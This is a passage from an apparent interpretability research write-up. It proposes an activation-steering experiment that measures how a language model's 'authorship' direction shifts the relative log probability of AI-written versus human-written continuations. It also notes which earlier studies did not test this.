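If L is the log probability of the AI continuation minus that of the human one, the effect of steering along the direction v is L(+v) − L(−v). The researchers would compare this effect with those of random directions and a formality direction. The two continuations would be matched in style so that a direction carrying only style should have little effect. Steering must stop before the continuation begins, because it could otherwise directly raise the probability of words typical of AI text.

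If the effect on the continuations were large but the verdict did not change, authorship information would be shaping the writing by a route that the verdict doesn't depend on. If neither changed, we could conclude little, because the direction might not be the one the model uses.

None of the studies above ran this experiment. Laubrock, like Ackerman and Panickssery, steered the activations but measured only the model's answers about who wrote the text. The steering in *From Simulation to Enaction* changed next-word probabilities, but it used a direction for surprise rather than authorship.
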